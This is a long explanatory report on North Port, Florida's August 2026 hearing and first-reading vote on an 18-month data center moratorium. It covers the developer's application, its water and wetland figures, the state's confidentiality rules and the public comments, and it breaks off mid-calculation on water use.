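# The North Port, Florida hearing on halting data centers

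## North Port and how a Florida city pauses development

On Monday, August 31, 2026, the City Commission of North Port, Florida, opened a public hearing on a proposed 18-month moratorium, a temporary legal pause, on data centers. The commissioners voted 4-1, after midnight, to advance the measure. *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall*, a story by the local nonprofit newsroom Suncoast Searchlight, reports that nearly seven hours passed between the start of public comment and the vote. This was a first reading, the first of two votes a city ordinance needs, so the moratorium did not take effect. The vote also did not prohibit data centers or reject the application already before the city, as Doleatto reported in *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

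That application came from North Port Holdings 300 LLC, which wants to build a data center campus of about 896,000 square feet in the city's thinly populated northeast. The commission voted 4–1, with Commissioner Demetrius Petrow voting no because he wanted the pause to stop work on that application entirely.

### The city and its officials

North Port is the southernmost city in Sarasota County, about midway between Tampa and Fort Myers. It incorporated in 1959 and covers 104.1 square miles, making it one of the largest cities in Florida by area. Its population rose by almost half, from 64,472 in 2016 to 96,301 in 2025, according to the city's *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report*. By late 2026, the city listed its population as 100,652 on its website.

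Bookstein's (2026) report for the community radio station WSLR, *In North Port, hundreds protest data centers*, described North Port as a fast-growing bedroom community, where residents largely work elsewhere. It has more residents than any other city in the county and nearly twice as many as the city of Sarasota. Bookstein also called it one of the most reliably Republican cities in one of Florida's reddest counties, though city elections are nonpartisan. Hundreds of its residents nevertheless turned out to ask for more regulation of a private project.

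The city is mostly residential, and property taxes supply about 40 percent of the revenue budgeted for its General Fund, which pays for most ordinary services. Few people at the hearing spoke in favor of data centers, but some of those who did said a large, expensive building would add to that revenue.

North Port has a commission-manager government. Voters elect five commissioners to staggered four-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. The commissioners adopt the city's laws, set its taxes, approve its budget and choose a mayor from among themselves each year. At the time of the hearing, the mayor was Pete Emrich and the vice mayor was Barbara Langdon. The other three commissioners were Petrow, David Duval and Phil Stokes, who had been mayor a year earlier. Emrich and Stokes held the two seats up for election in November 2026, according to Faust's *Candidate Handbook 2026*, the city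 clerk's guide for candidates.

The commission also hires the city manager, the city attorney and the city clerk. The manager is the chief administrative officer and directs the departments, including the development staff who check building proposals against the city's code. Jerome Fletcher was city manager in August, and the commission accepted his resignation on November 13, 2026. The city attorney, Michael Fuino, advised the commissioners on the law, and his warning about a possible lawsuit did much to shape the moratorium.

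The commissioners write the rules, and the manager's staff apply them to each project. A moratorium is a rule, so it came to the commission for a vote.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, called servers, that store and process information for people elsewhere. The servers stand in tall metal racks, and the site also has network equipment, cooling machinery, and transformers and switchgear to bring in electricity. Email, online banking, streaming video and cloud storage all run in data centers, and did so long before the current boom in artificial intelligence.

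AI has raised the demand for data centers in two ways. Developers first have to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers by running large amounts of text, images or other data through it, often on thousands of processors for weeks or months. Once the model is in use, answering each question takes more computation. Companies do both jobs mostly on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A recent high-end GPU draws around a kilowatt, about as much as a microwave oven. Operators pack GPUs closely together, so a rack built for AI can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary servers might draw 10.

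Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Chips slow down or fail when they get too hot, so the cooling has to run day and night. The amount of water needed depends heavily on the design. Some systems cool by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced. Others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and release the heat through fans and chillers, which saves water but generally uses more electricity. Two data centers with the same electrical demand can therefore use very different amounts of water, and a figure for a data center's water use means little unless the cooling system is also known.

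Data centers have backup generators because customers expect uninterrupted service. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel engines start up. A large diesel generator supplies perhaps two or three megawatts, so backing up a 50-megawatt load in full would take around twenty of them, plus spares. Operators also run the engines at intervals to test them. Hurricanes can knock out electricity in this part of Florida for days, so the generators might have to run for a long time.

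### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A data center's size is usually given in megawatts (MW), which people easily mistake for an amount of electricity used. A megawatt is a million watts, and watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, just as distance is speed multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour.

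At the hearing the figure for the North Port project was an estimated 50 MW. If the site drew that much without a break for a year, the energy would come to

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 megawatt-hours.

A real data center would use less, since demand rises and falls and operators rarely run at the limit. The highest power draw determines how big a utility's wires, substations and power plants have to be, while the total energy used determines how much fuel the plants burn.

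Duval told the audience that 50 MW was roughly enough to power every home in the city, Suncoast Searchlight reported. That is reasonably accurate as an average. If about two and a half people live in each home, North Port has some 40,000 homes, and 50 MW would supply each with about 1.25 kilowatts. That is nearly 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, close to what a typical American household uses. Florida households tend to use more because of air conditioning, and a house may draw several kilowatts at once on a hot afternoon, so 50 MW would not meet the homes' peak demand in August.

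The 50 MW estimate also matters legally. A 2026 Florida law, SB 484, treats a single location as a large-scale data center when its expected monthly peak load is at least 50 MW, so the estimate is exactly at the threshold.

### How a moratorium works

A moratorium postpones decisions about a kind of development for a fixed period. The *Frequently Asked Questions* that Charlotte, North Carolina, wrote for its own data center moratorium defines the term as a temporary pause on new approvals, such as zoning or building permits. Projects in Charlotte that already had approval could go ahead. Projects that have applied but are not yet approved are harder to deal with, and each local government has to decide how to treat them in the text of its own measure.

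A Florida city pauses development by passing an ordinance, which is a local law. State law requires the city to read a proposed ordinance on at least two separate days before adopting it. North Port's commissioners began this process on July 21, when they voted unanimously to schedule a vote on an 18-month moratorium as soon as the law allowed (Lechtenstein, *North Port headed towards data center moratorium*, 2026). City staff and the city attorney then had to draft the ordinance.

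At the first reading, the commissioners discuss the ordinance, hear public comment, make any changes, and vote on whether to advance it to a second reading. The pause becomes law only if they approve the ordinance again at the second reading. The time between readings lets residents and landowners review the text and raise objections, and lets the commissioners reconsider. Lakeland, another Florida city that took up a data center moratorium in 2026, planned to take public comment at both readings, according to Tampa Bay 28.

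North Port's second reading was due on September 22, about three weeks after the first. Press coverage sometimes treated the two votes as one. In a report that aired on September 8, Bookstein said the commission had passed the moratorium, but only the first vote had taken place. Sarasota Magazine reported on September 23 that the commission had adopted it.

The pause has to last long enough for the city to write the rules it lacks. North Port's Unified Land Development Code, which governs land use and building, contained no standards specific to data centers. Petrow noted at the July 21 meeting that city code did not define a large-scale data center. "How do we even regulate this topic?" he asked, according to WGCU's *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium* (2026). Without a pause, developers could file applications while the city drafted its rules,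 and staff might have to judge those applications by the old code.

Petrow favored allowing 18 months to draft the rules. Langdon preferred six, and wanted workshops so that commissioners could learn about the types of data center before legislating. She also worried that overly broad rules would keep out things the city might want. A long pause gives staff more time for studies and hearings, but it makes landowners wait longer for an answer and takes some pressure off the city to finish. Eighteen months from autumn 2026 runs into early 2028.

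Many residents wanted a ban instead of a moratorium. "We need a permanent ban," resident Tim Ritchie told the commissioners in July, and several speakers asked for the same at the August hearing. A ban takes a use off the list of things an owner may build until a later commission repeals it or a court strikes it down. When a moratorium expires, the city goes back to deciding applications, under new rules if it has written them. Those rules could be strict enough to discourage most developers, or they could set conditions on noise and water and let projects through. A commissioner could therefore vote for the moratorium without having decided whether data centers belong in North Port.

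A denial applies to only one application, and the city has to base it on the standards in its code. Another developer could then file for a similar project, and the rejected applicant may be able to correct the faults and reapply. North Port had no data center standards, so staff would have had to find reasons for a denial in general rules not written for data centers. The moratorium let the city postpone that decision. It covered all new data center applications, and the commission added special terms for the one already filed: staff could keep reviewing it, but the city could not give final approval during the pause.

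North Port was one of several Florida governments to pause data center development in 2026. Sarasota, Manatee and DeSoto counties had put new proposals on hold by the end of August, as had Lakeland, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026). Palm Beach County followed two days after North Port's second reading, as Dorsainvil reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium* (2026), and Martin County in late October, as Sutton reported in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development* (2026). Lakeland, Palm Beach and Martin each chose one year, six months shorter than North Port's term.

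## What the developer applied to build

North Port Holdings 300 LLC filed its plans on the evening of July 20, 2026, the night before the commissioners began discussing a moratorium, according to *Data Center Application Info*, the City of North Port's web page about the project. City staff checked the filing for completeness and asked the company to supply what was missing. The company submitted a revised version on August 31, minutes into the hearing. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from that revision, which *New North Port Data Center Filings Detail Water Use, Wetland Impacts* (Doleatto, 2026) described ten days later.

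City manager Jerome Fletcher confirmed on July 21 that the city had received one application for a possible data center, WGCU reported, but nobody at the meeting named the project or the developer. When Lechtenstein asked for details, the city's communications office replied that the project was temporarily exempt from disclosure because Florida law keeps a private business's plans to locate, relocate or expand in the state confidential. Commissioner Phil Stokes, impatient with debating safeguards for an unknown project, asked, "What the heck are they really thinking they're gonna build here?"

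### The campus

The company wants to build seven buildings totaling about 896,000 square feet, including about 123,200 square feet of offices. Both numbers divide evenly by seven, so the plan may be for seven buildings of the same design, each with 128,000 square feet, including 17,600 of offices. The other 772,800 square feet would hold the data center and the rooms that support its operation, maintenance and security.

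The site covers about 112 acres north of Interstate 75 and south of Yorkshire Street, near the Charlotte County border. If all seven buildings had a single story, they would cover about 21 acres. Stormwater ponds would take up about 22.5 acres, or 20 percent of the site. The ponds would collect runoff from roofs and pavement and release it slowly.

The applicant proposes to extend public water lines to the property and treat the campus's wastewater on site instead of sending it to a public treatment plant.

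The plans also show a future electrical substation, which would lower the voltage from a transmission line to a level the buildings can use. The company has not yet asked the city to approve the substation and intends to design and submit it separately. Engineers size a substation for the load it will serve, so its design would probably be better evidence of the project's electricity demand than anything in the current application.

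The data center is one part of Deep Park, a mixed-use concept covering about 282 acres. The same company submitted a master concept plan for the whole property, which it was not obliged to do. Such a plan gives a broad picture of what an owner might build over time and where, while the data center application is a site and development plan for particular buildings. The concept plan divides Deep Park into three areas, which the company calls pods:

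- about 62 acres nearest the interstate, for restaurants, bars, hotels and light industry
- 107 acres of housing of various types
- 112 acres for banks, offices, storage and the data center

The last of these areas is as large as the site in the data center application. If they are the same land, the data center campus would leave little room for the banks and storage. The concept also includes parks, trails and a transportation network meant to let people live and work in the same place, so some of Deep Park's future residents could live next to the data center.

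### The applicant and its land

North Port Holdings 300 LLC gives a mailing address in Valley Stream, New York. It lists Avshalom Peretz as a representative and Avi Peretz as its agent, Doleatto reported. Developers commonly set up a limited liability company to hold a single property, and the company's name reveals little about who is financing the project or who will run it.

The company bought land in Sarasota County in November 2022, more than three and a half years before it filed its application. Doleatto found a warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees that it owns the property, showing that SRQ–Tropical Land LLC sold the company dozens of parcels for $1.74 million. If those parcels made up exactly the 282 acres of Deep Park, the company paid about $6,200 an acre. That is only a rough estimate for the site, because the revised application identifies just three parcels for the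 data center and the deed may cover land elsewhere in the county.

A map published with Bookstein's report shows where land held by North Port Holdings 300 and by another company, North Port Equities, lies in relation to the Orange Hammock Wildlife Management Area, a tract of public conservation land.

### The "employment epicenter"

Florida requires every city to adopt a long-range comprehensive plan that its zoning has to follow. Since 2002, North Port's plan has placed this property in Activity Center 6, which it describes as an "employment epicenter." The uses allowed there include shops, offices, warehouses, light and heavy industry, recreation facilities and apartments.

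The city's summary of these uses does not mention data centers, but it is not a complete list. Since North Port's code had no standards for data centers either, the applicant had to argue that the project fit the plan's general language. It wrote in the application that the data center "directly advances this vision" by bringing a "substantial employment focused use" to an area the city had set aside for intensive development. It also promised private investment, technology jobs and a more varied tax base.

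The passages the city quotes from the application do not include the number of jobs the project would create. This is a weak point in the applicant's argument, because data centers employ few people for their size once construction ends. However, the designation already allows warehouses, which also tend to have few workers per square foot, and heavy industry, which can be noisier than a data center. An owner could reasonably have bought this land expecting to build something large on it.

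In the *Second Statement of Information Needed* (2026), Florida Department of Commerce reviewers commenting on a different development, City Park, wrote that data centers can significantly affect state and regional resources and that it was "imperative" not to classify them simply as "office" or "industrial." They wanted the developer to provide data and analysis with its application. They also wanted the development order, the document that grants approval, to include specific mitigation measures, so that the developer would not rely on ordinary building standards when it later sought permits. The comments do not bind North Port, but the same problem arises there because the designation makes the site suitable for large employers in general without limiting a data center's water use, noise or electrical load.

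### The water analysis

According to the water analysis in the revised application, the project would need an estimated average of 15,500 gallons of potable (drinking-quality) water a day from the public supply. The highest daily demand would be 23,250 gallons, and the flow in the busiest hour would be about 43 gallons a minute.

To compare the hourly peak with the average, both have to be in the same unit. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so 15,500 gallons a day is about 10.8 gallons a minute. The ratios are then:

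23,250 ÷ 15,500 = 1.5

43 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 4

Engineers often estimate peaks by multiplying an average by standard factors, and the round ratios here suggest that the applicant's consultant did so. If so, the two peaks depend entirely on the 15,500-gallon average and what it includes, and they provide no separate evidence about how the equipment would behave on a hot afternoon.

Doleatto found that the analysis did not clearly identify the cooling technology or explain whether the figures included any water used for cooling. One way to test this is to ask how much water the offices alone might need. Florida's rules for onsite sewage systems give a rate for office buildings of 15 gallons a day for every 100 square feet, or 15 gallons for each worker on an eight-hour shift, whichever is greater. These are rates for sewage, but nearly all the water people use inside an office goes down a drain. For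 123,200 square feet of offices, the estimate is

123,200 ÷ 100 × 15 = 18,480 gallons a day.

That is more than the 15,500 gallons the applicant listed for the entire campus, so the offices alone could account for the whole figure, with none left for cooling.

This estimate is probably high, because designers use such rates to make sure a system is big enough. At 15 gallons per worker, 15,500 gallons a day would serve about 1,030 workers, likely far more than a campus of this kind would employ. If the offices were half empty, several thousand gallons a day would be available for other purposes.

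Even all 15,500 gallons a day would not be enough for much evaporative cooling. Evaporating that much water would remove heat at a steady rate of about 1.6 MW, roughly 3 percent of the heat from a 50 MW load. If the campus did draw 50 MW, either its main cooling system would evaporate little water, the system would get water from another source, or the analysis left cooling out. A closed loop could realistically cool the campus with little evaporation, but the applicant would need to confirm this.

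A man who wanted to operate a data center of nearly 20 MW in or near Pasco County, Florida, told commissioners there that his 200,000-square-foot building would use no water for cooling and only about 200,000 gallons for restrooms, Tampa Bay 28 reported. He compared this favorably with a coffee shop's use, so he presumably meant 200,000 gallons a year, or about 550 a day. The North Port project's water estimate is about six times as high per square foot. The difference might come from the large amount of office space in the North Port plan, a more cautious method of estimating, or a use of water that the applicant has not described.

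State officials have also challenged a developer's water estimate. After the city of Fort Meade approved an agreement for a data center of 4.4 million square feet, the Florida Department of Commerce (2026) wrote to the mayor that an estimate of 50,000 gallons a day was "woefully underestimated." That is about 11 gallons a day for every 1,000 square feet, compared with 17 in North Port's estimate. The state's criticism suggests that an applicant's estimate needs checking against the actual cooling design, which North Port did not have. It does not show that North Port's figure is wrong, because the Fort Meade project would draw far more electricity.

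### Wetlands and wildlife

The company's environmental consultant found six wetlands on the site, covering about 4.34 acres. It also found about 1.47 acres of other surface water in two areas of "hydric" ditches, which are dug through wet soil. The project would affect all six wetlands and both ditch areas, which together make up about 5 percent of the data center site.

The applicant would offset the loss of about 4.14 acres of wetland by buying credits from the Myakka Mitigation Bank. A mitigation bank is land whose owner earns credits by restoring or protecting wetlands there. Developers who destroy wetlands elsewhere can buy those credits instead of creating replacements themselves. The purchase may compensate for the damage across the wider region, but it would not restore the wetlands in the Yorkshire area.

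The number of credits the developer has to buy depends on the wetlands' condition as well as their acreage. Florida regulators score a wetland's condition, including its water, vegetation and surroundings, from 0 to 1, then multiply the loss in score by the area. Destroying 4.14 acres with a hypothetical score of 0.8 would cause a loss of about 3.3 units, compared with about 1.7 if the score were 0.4. The consultant judged that past disturbance and invasive plants had diminished the wetlands' ecological value. The lower the score regulators accept, the fewer credits the developer has to buy.

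The consultant may well be right, since old ditches and invasive plants are common on drained land in Florida. But it worked for the applicant, and the city had not commissioned an independent study to compare with its findings.

The consultant also found several burrows that gopher tortoises might be using. Florida lists the gopher tortoise as threatened, and many other animals shelter in its burrows. The consultant recommended surveying all suitable habitat within 90 days before construction or land clearing. If the survey found tortoises in or near the area to be cleared, the developer would need a state permit to relocate them, which would add work and expense but not necessarily stop the project.

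The assessment listed other protected species that could live on or near the property: the eastern indigo snake, the wood stork, the Florida bonneted bat, the burrowing owl and the Florida sandhill crane. The consultant saw none of them during its fieldwork, but that is only weak evidence that they are absent, especially for the bat, which flies at night, and the snake, which often hides in tortoise burrows.

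### The missing load, cooling system and tenant

The revised documents did not state a definite electrical load, and the public record does not show where the 50 MW figure quoted at the hearing came from. Suncoast Searchlight gave it as an estimate and attributed it to Commissioner David Duval. A resident, Dominic Faircloth, also called the project a "50-megawatt" data center at the hearing. The developer had no representative there to confirm or correct the number.

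Duval may have taken the figure from the July filing or from city staff. Fifty megawatts is also SB 484's threshold for a large-scale data center, so someone may have mistaken it for an estimate of this project's demand. Without a document from the applicant, both explanations are guesses.

The size of the buildings suggests the load could be higher than 50 MW, which is about 56 watts per square foot over 896,000 square feet. The smaller data center described to Pasco commissioners would draw about 100 watts per square foot. The Fort Meade project would need 1,200 MW, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer to building Florida's first hysperscale AI* (2026), which works out to about 270 watts per square foot. North Port's seven buildings would draw about 90 MW at the Pasco density and more than 240 MW at the Fort Meade density. Floor space is only a rough guide, because the load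 depends on the kind of servers inside and the North Port plan includes a lot of offices. Still, 50 MW looks low for a campus this large, and nothing in the filing held the developer to it.

The published accounts of the application do not name a tenant either. A developer often builds the data center and leases it to a company that installs its own computers, and that company's needs largely determine the electrical load and the cooling. North Port Holdings 300 may have left out those details because it had not yet found a tenant. Fort Meade's planning commission recommended a 20-year agreement with its developer while it was unclear who would lease or buy that data center.

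Some developers provide this information early. Herman (2026) reported in *Developers Push Massive Data Center Complex in DeSoto County* that DCIP Group, which wants to build near Arcadia in neighboring DeSoto County, named both a load and a cooling method, a closed loop. The North Port documents did not even show whether the applicant had begun the review that Florida Power & Light, the electric utility, requires of very large customers. That review starts with a grid study, which the prospective customer pays for and which generally takes six to nine months.

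## How the hearing came about and how it ran

### The July 21 meeting

The commissioners took up data centers at their regular meeting on July 21, about two weeks after Sarasota County froze data center applications. Thirteen residents spoke, all against data centers, and officials read many more comments aloud, Lechtenstein reported. Speakers wore purple "No Data Centers" shirts. North Port Holdings 300 had filed its plans only the evening before, so opponents had probably organized in response to projects elsewhere in the region.

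Some of their complaints went beyond the environment. Robin San Vicente told the commissioners that a hyperscale data center, the largest kind, would interfere with residents' "right to quiet enjoyment" and take up city services in an emergency, according to WGCU.

After more than two hours of discussion, all five commissioners voted to schedule a hearing on an 18-month moratorium. They wanted the moratorium to cover approvals as well as new applications, and to include anything developers had already submitted. They wanted the last condition because of the one application on file.

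The commissioners disagreed about how fast to move. Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon, who wanted a six-month pause and time to learn about data centers first, offered an amendment to schedule a community workshop. She also wanted to extend the noise ordinance to cover the sounds a typical data center makes and to collect the staff's suggestions for changing the land development code. She hoped to have the changes in place around January 2027, about six months away, which fit the shorter pause.

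Commissioner Phil Stokes replied that the commission could only "sit and hypothesize" about such effects until it knew what the applicant planned to build and what technology the applicant would use to limit those effects. The amendment passed 3-2, with Stokes and Demetrius Petrow against. Stokes then moved to have staff schedule the moratorium hearing as soon as possible in August. That motion passed 4-1, with Langdon against. She saw no value in rushing the staff and the city attorney, because the moratorium was "already retroactive."

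Her argument depended on the city being able to stop an application filed before the moratorium. If it could, a delay of a few weeks would do no harm, since the moratorium would also apply to anything developers filed in the meantime. City attorney Michael Fuino cast doubt on that ability on August 31. Stokes's position also had a problem, because he wanted to see the project's details before discussing safeguards, and the city was then withholding them from the public.

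The city scheduled the hearing Stokes wanted for August 31 and the workshop Langdon wanted for September 3. In *North Port to host a Commission Workshop on data centers* (2026), published on August 11, the city wrote that it had designed the workshop to "move beyond speculation." Because the hearing came first, residents commented and the commissioners took their first vote three days before the electric utility and the regional water authority presented.

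### Why the public knew so little

The city relied on a Florida statute about businesses deciding where to locate when it told Lechtenstein that the project's records were exempt from disclosure. Governments that want to attract employers generally defend such exemptions by arguing that a company will not discuss its plans if competitors and landowners can read them.

A business gets the exemption by asking an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential. It must ask before signing any agreement for economic incentives. The information then stays confidential for 12 months or until it comes out some other way, whichever happens first.

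In an older text of the statute, the Florida Senate's *Confidentiality of records*, "economic development agency" includes a city's own development agency or, if the city has none, the officers or employees whose job is to promote local business. A city can therefore hold confidential business plans in one office while another reviews the same company's site plan. In its statement, as Lechtenstein reported it, North Port did not mention a written request from the company or explain why an exemption for information given to an economic development agency would cover a plan filed for staff to check against the building rules.

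A business can normally ask for up to 12 more months of confidentiality, which the agency may grant if it finds that the business is still actively considering the move. The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 484* (2026) ended that extension for data centers on July 1, three weeks before the July meeting. The change applies to data centers of any size, while the law's rules on electricity and water permits are mainly for those expected to reach 50 MW.

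Data center developers can thus keep their plans confidential for one year instead of two. Two years was once the standard period for every business. The Florida Senate's *Review of Public Records Exemption Relating to Economic Development Agencies* (2000) describes an exemption that lasted 24 months from the request for confidentiality. But SB 484 did little for people in North Port, who wanted to know about the project in its first weeks, because it left the first 12 months of confidentiality in place.

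In practice the secrecy ended much sooner, and the application itself stayed secret for six weeks at most. By August 31 residents were quoting the project's approximate size at the podium, and City of North Port staff later posted application documents on the city's website.

One item the commissioners postponed on August 31 would have set up a process for notifying them about nondisclosure agreements. Doleatto did not report whether anyone at the city had signed one for Deep Park. SB 484 has no provision on such agreements, so the commissioners would need their own rule if they wanted to know when staff were bound by one.

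### The night of August 31

The commission held the hearing as a special meeting on a Monday evening. Suncoast Searchlight reported that the line for the metal detector wound around a 50-foot corridor. Dozens of people waited in an overflow room, and others filled the chairs in the upstairs lobby and lined the halls until their turn at the microphone. A few minutes into the meeting, the developer resubmitted its application online.

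The City of North Port's *City Commission Policy* (2021) sets the order of a public hearing. At first reading, the clerk reads the entire ordinance unless the commissioners unanimously agree to hear only the title. The responsible city official and the staff then present the item, the commissioners ask questions, and members of the public comment. The mayor then closes the hearing and asks for a motion, which the commissioners debate before voting. The commissioners therefore could not begin their formal debate until public comment ended.

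The public had three ways to comment, which the City of North Port's *City Commission Policy — Public Comment* (2020) sets out:

- Anyone in the building could fill out a card and speak for three minutes. The clerk accepted cards until the mayor closed public comment, so people could still sign up while others were talking.
- Anyone could send a comment of up to 2,000 characters through an online form, and the clerk would read it aloud.
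- Anyone could leave a voicemail of up to two minutes and 15 seconds, and the city would play it.

Many local governments accept written comments but only give copies to the members and file them. Suncoast Searchlight called North Port's practice of reading them aloud unique. An online comment of the maximum length, about 330 words, takes more than two minutes to read, so someone who stayed home could use nearly as much of the meeting as someone who spoke in person.

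The practice goes back to the COVID-19 pandemic. The city code had provided for commenting by filling out a speaker card and speaking at the podium. The City of North Port's *Emergency Order No. 2020-22* (2020) added other methods while the governor was encouraging people to avoid gatherings of more than 50. The commission adopted a permanent policy that October and has kept it, with amendments, since crowds returned, so methods meant to replace attendance now supplement it.

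The online form and the voicemail line both closed an hour before the meeting, so everyone who used them commented before the developer resubmitted its plans. People who spoke at the meeting had little chance to read the new version, and hardly any of them could have considered its water analysis or environmental assessment.

As the evening went on, speakers strayed from the topic. They complained about overdevelopment, corporate greed and the price of gas and groceries, and one brought up the 1969 Battle of Hamburger Hill in the Vietnam War. Everyone could address the commission, but most people did not stay to hear the commissioners debate. The crowd had shrunk from hundreds to a dozen or so opponents by the time the commissioners voted after midnight.

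Possibly because of the late hour, the commissioners also postponed three related items to September 8: the process for nondisclosure agreements, the drafting of land-use rules for data centers, and a second look at which projects staff can approve without a commission vote.

City policy is to make "every effort" to hold one of an ordinance's two readings in the daytime and the other in the evening. But the commission scheduled both readings of the moratorium for the evening, which suited people who work during the day.

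### Who spoke

Suncoast Searchlight described a crowd that ranged from young liberals to blue-collar workers in "Gulf of America" T-shirts. Bookstein recorded several speakers whose politics don't usually favor more regulation.

Dominic Faircloth introduced himself as John Connor, who leads the human resistance against a hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. He called the project an "industrial military surveillance data center" and objected to what the computers might do as much as to the building that would hold them.

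Some people had argued that a data center would bring revenue to the city. Gigi Lookoff, a homeschooling mother of four, answered that the city should spend less. She said her family lives on a budget and dries its clothes on a line. She expected the city to waste any new revenue: "When the money's there, you're going to blow it." She objected to the revenue itself, so a higher estimate of a data center's taxes would not have changed her mind. Her children spoke after her and presented their own research.

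Lori Lynch, a born-again Christian, saw the issue as biblical because, in Lynch's view, people are destroying what God created. Lynch also spoke about clean water, farms, threatened wildlife and Flock cameras, which police departments and other customers use to read the license plates of passing cars. Like Faircloth, Lynch connected data centers with surveillance. A city can't easily address that fear through zoning, which can limit a building's height or noise but has little to do with the information on its servers.

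Garin Tuiyev, who was born in the Soviet Union, told the commissioners that ordinary people there had no say, and that big business, the mafia and the government ran everything after the Soviet collapse. Tuiyev called big business "essential" for goods and commerce, but wanted them to think about the long-term effects on children and grandchildren.

These speakers agreed more on the result they wanted than on their reasons. Rules on water and noise might satisfy someone like Tuiyev but would not satisfy someone who objects to surveillance or thinks the city should not have the money.

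John Krebsbach was the only person to speak in favor of data centers at the podium, by Suncoast Searchlight's count. He asked the city to at least consider the benefits, and mentioned the property taxes a data center might pay. The whole building booed him as he returned to his seat. He told the newsroom afterward that the revenue could help pay for infrastructure, and that he had expected many people to "come in with emotion" about something new when they should look at the facts. A commissioner could vote for the moratorium and still study the benefits while it lasted.

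### Counting the comments

The three local accounts of the hearing give different numbers:

| Account | People present | Comments | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suncoast Searchlight | Hundreds | More than 400 | Three, one of them in person |
| Bookstein | More than 400 | Over 180 "comments and voicemails" | No count |
| Doleatto | Hundreds | No count | Two described, plus others with conditions |

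The first two accounts would agree if Bookstein's 180 were only the online comments and voicemails and Suncoast Searchlight's 400 included everyone. About 220 people would then have spoken in person. At three minutes each, they alone would have needed

220 × 3 = 660 minutes, or 11 hours.

The session took just under 7 hours, or 420 minutes, from the first comment to the vote, so most people must have stopped well short of the limit. One voicemail that Bookstein quoted is about 60 words long and would take about 25 seconds to play. If all 180 remote comments were that short, they would have taken 75 minutes and left 345 minutes for the 220 speakers, or about 94 seconds each. That average assumes the commissioners' debate and the walks to the podium took almost no time.

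Some of the 400 may not have spoken. North Port lets people mark support or opposition on a card, and the clerk's staff read the position into the record. Reading a name and the word "opposed" takes a few seconds, so many such cards would raise the total without making the hearing much longer. One of the two reporters may also have confused the number of attendees with the number of comments. The city's web page on the application lists the meeting but gives no count. The clerk's official record should settle the question, because city policy requires it to include every comment that met the rules.

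The difference over favorable comments is smaller than it looks. Doleatto described one commenter who praised data centers as a tax base because they bring a lot of taxable investment and few new residents who need services. Another commenter opposed the moratorium, noting that the city had designated the land for employment in 2002. He also argued that the application did not show the project to be "hyperscale" or inherently dangerous, and that it might bring technology jobs closer to residents who commute. Both could be among Suncoast Searchlight's three. The first may have been Krebsbach, who also talked about taxes.

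Doleatto's other speakers acknowledged the possible jobs, investment and tax revenue but wanted enforceable limits on noise, resource use and infrastructure costs. A reporter sorting comments into for and against could reasonably have counted them as opponents, so "three in favor" does not mean that everyone else wanted a ban.

Even an exact count would be a poor guide to what North Port residents as a whole think. The city has about 100,000 residents, so 400 comments would come from at most 0.4 percent of them. The commenters also chose to take part, and someone who is mildly in favor of a data center, or does not care, has little reason to attend on a Monday night. Some commenters may not have lived in the city. On its *Public Comment* page, the City of North Port asks for a name, an email address and a phone number, but not a home address.

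Bookstein reported that many of the remote comments also seemed to come from the same script. City policy forbids people from using more than one method to get extra time, so if everyone followed the rules, each scripted message still came from a different person. But reading out a prepared text takes less effort than writing one, and the number of such messages depends partly on how well the organizers spread the word.

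The turnout is better evidence of how strongly the opponents felt. At a hearing on a similar measure in Pasco County, nearly 30 people spoke and the session took almost three hours, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium*. Only 13 people had spoken in North Port in July. People who will wait for hours to speak are likely to vote, and two of the five commission seats were on the ballot about nine weeks later.

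The Republican primary for governor in the summer of 2026 gives a broader but less direct measure of opinion on data centers. James Fishback, who ran partly on a promise to ban them outright, received about 10 percent of the statewide vote, and Byron Donalds won in a landslide. Voters had many other reasons to choose between the two, and the figure is not specific to North Port. Still, the result suggests that opposing data centers was not enough to win the primary, even among voters of the party that dominates the city.

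The city also ran a short survey before the September 3 workshop. According to the City of North Port's *Commission Workshop on Data Centers*, it was meant to find out which questions residents wanted the experts to answer. People again chose whether to respond, so this survey also could not show what share of the city opposed the project, which a poll of randomly chosen residents could have shown.

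## The objections and the evidence for them

The workshop on September 3 was the city's main attempt to answer residents' objections with outside experts. It lasted about four hours, and the commissioners held no vote. Each speaker gave a short presentation and took questions from the commissioners. The presenters were Florida Power & Light (FPL), the electric utility; the Peace River Manasota Regional Water Supply Authority, which supplies drinking water wholesale in four counties; and the Florida Digital Infrastructure and Security Alliance, an industry group. City staff had also invited environmental regulators and consultants, but they could not attend or did not respond, Doleatto reported.

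The alliance was about two months old. Garcia (2026) reported in *A data center roadshow launches in Florida* that it aimed to persuade local leaders to "compete" for data center investment. Its backers include FPL and two other large utilities, a contractor with billions of dollars of data center work, and a cryptocurrency company that has moved into AI data centers. FPL was therefore connected to two of the three presentations. That does not make its statements wrong, and readers can check many of them against its published rates. But all three presenters were there to talk about supply or the benefits of the industry. The City of North Port had advertised energy, water and infrastructure as the topics, while residents had also complained about noise, diesel exhaust and wildlife.

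### Water

One caller told the commissioners that data centers "drain millions of gallons of local water," without saying over what period. Even the applicant's low estimate of 15,500 gallons a day comes to 5.7 million gallons a year, but almost any large building uses millions of gallons over a long enough period.

It is more useful to compare the estimate with the city's supply. North Port has an allocation of 2.9 million gallons a day from the regional water authority:

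15,500 ÷ 2,900,000 ≈ 0.5 percent.

The share would be 0.8 percent on the applicant's highest-demand day. The city also treats water from Myakkahatchee Creek, so the share of its whole supply would be smaller. If the campus really used so little, water would be a weak reason to oppose it.

The doubt is about cooling, which the applicant's figure may leave out. A 50 MW load running all day uses at most

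50,000 kilowatts × 24 hours = 1.2 million kilowatt-hours.

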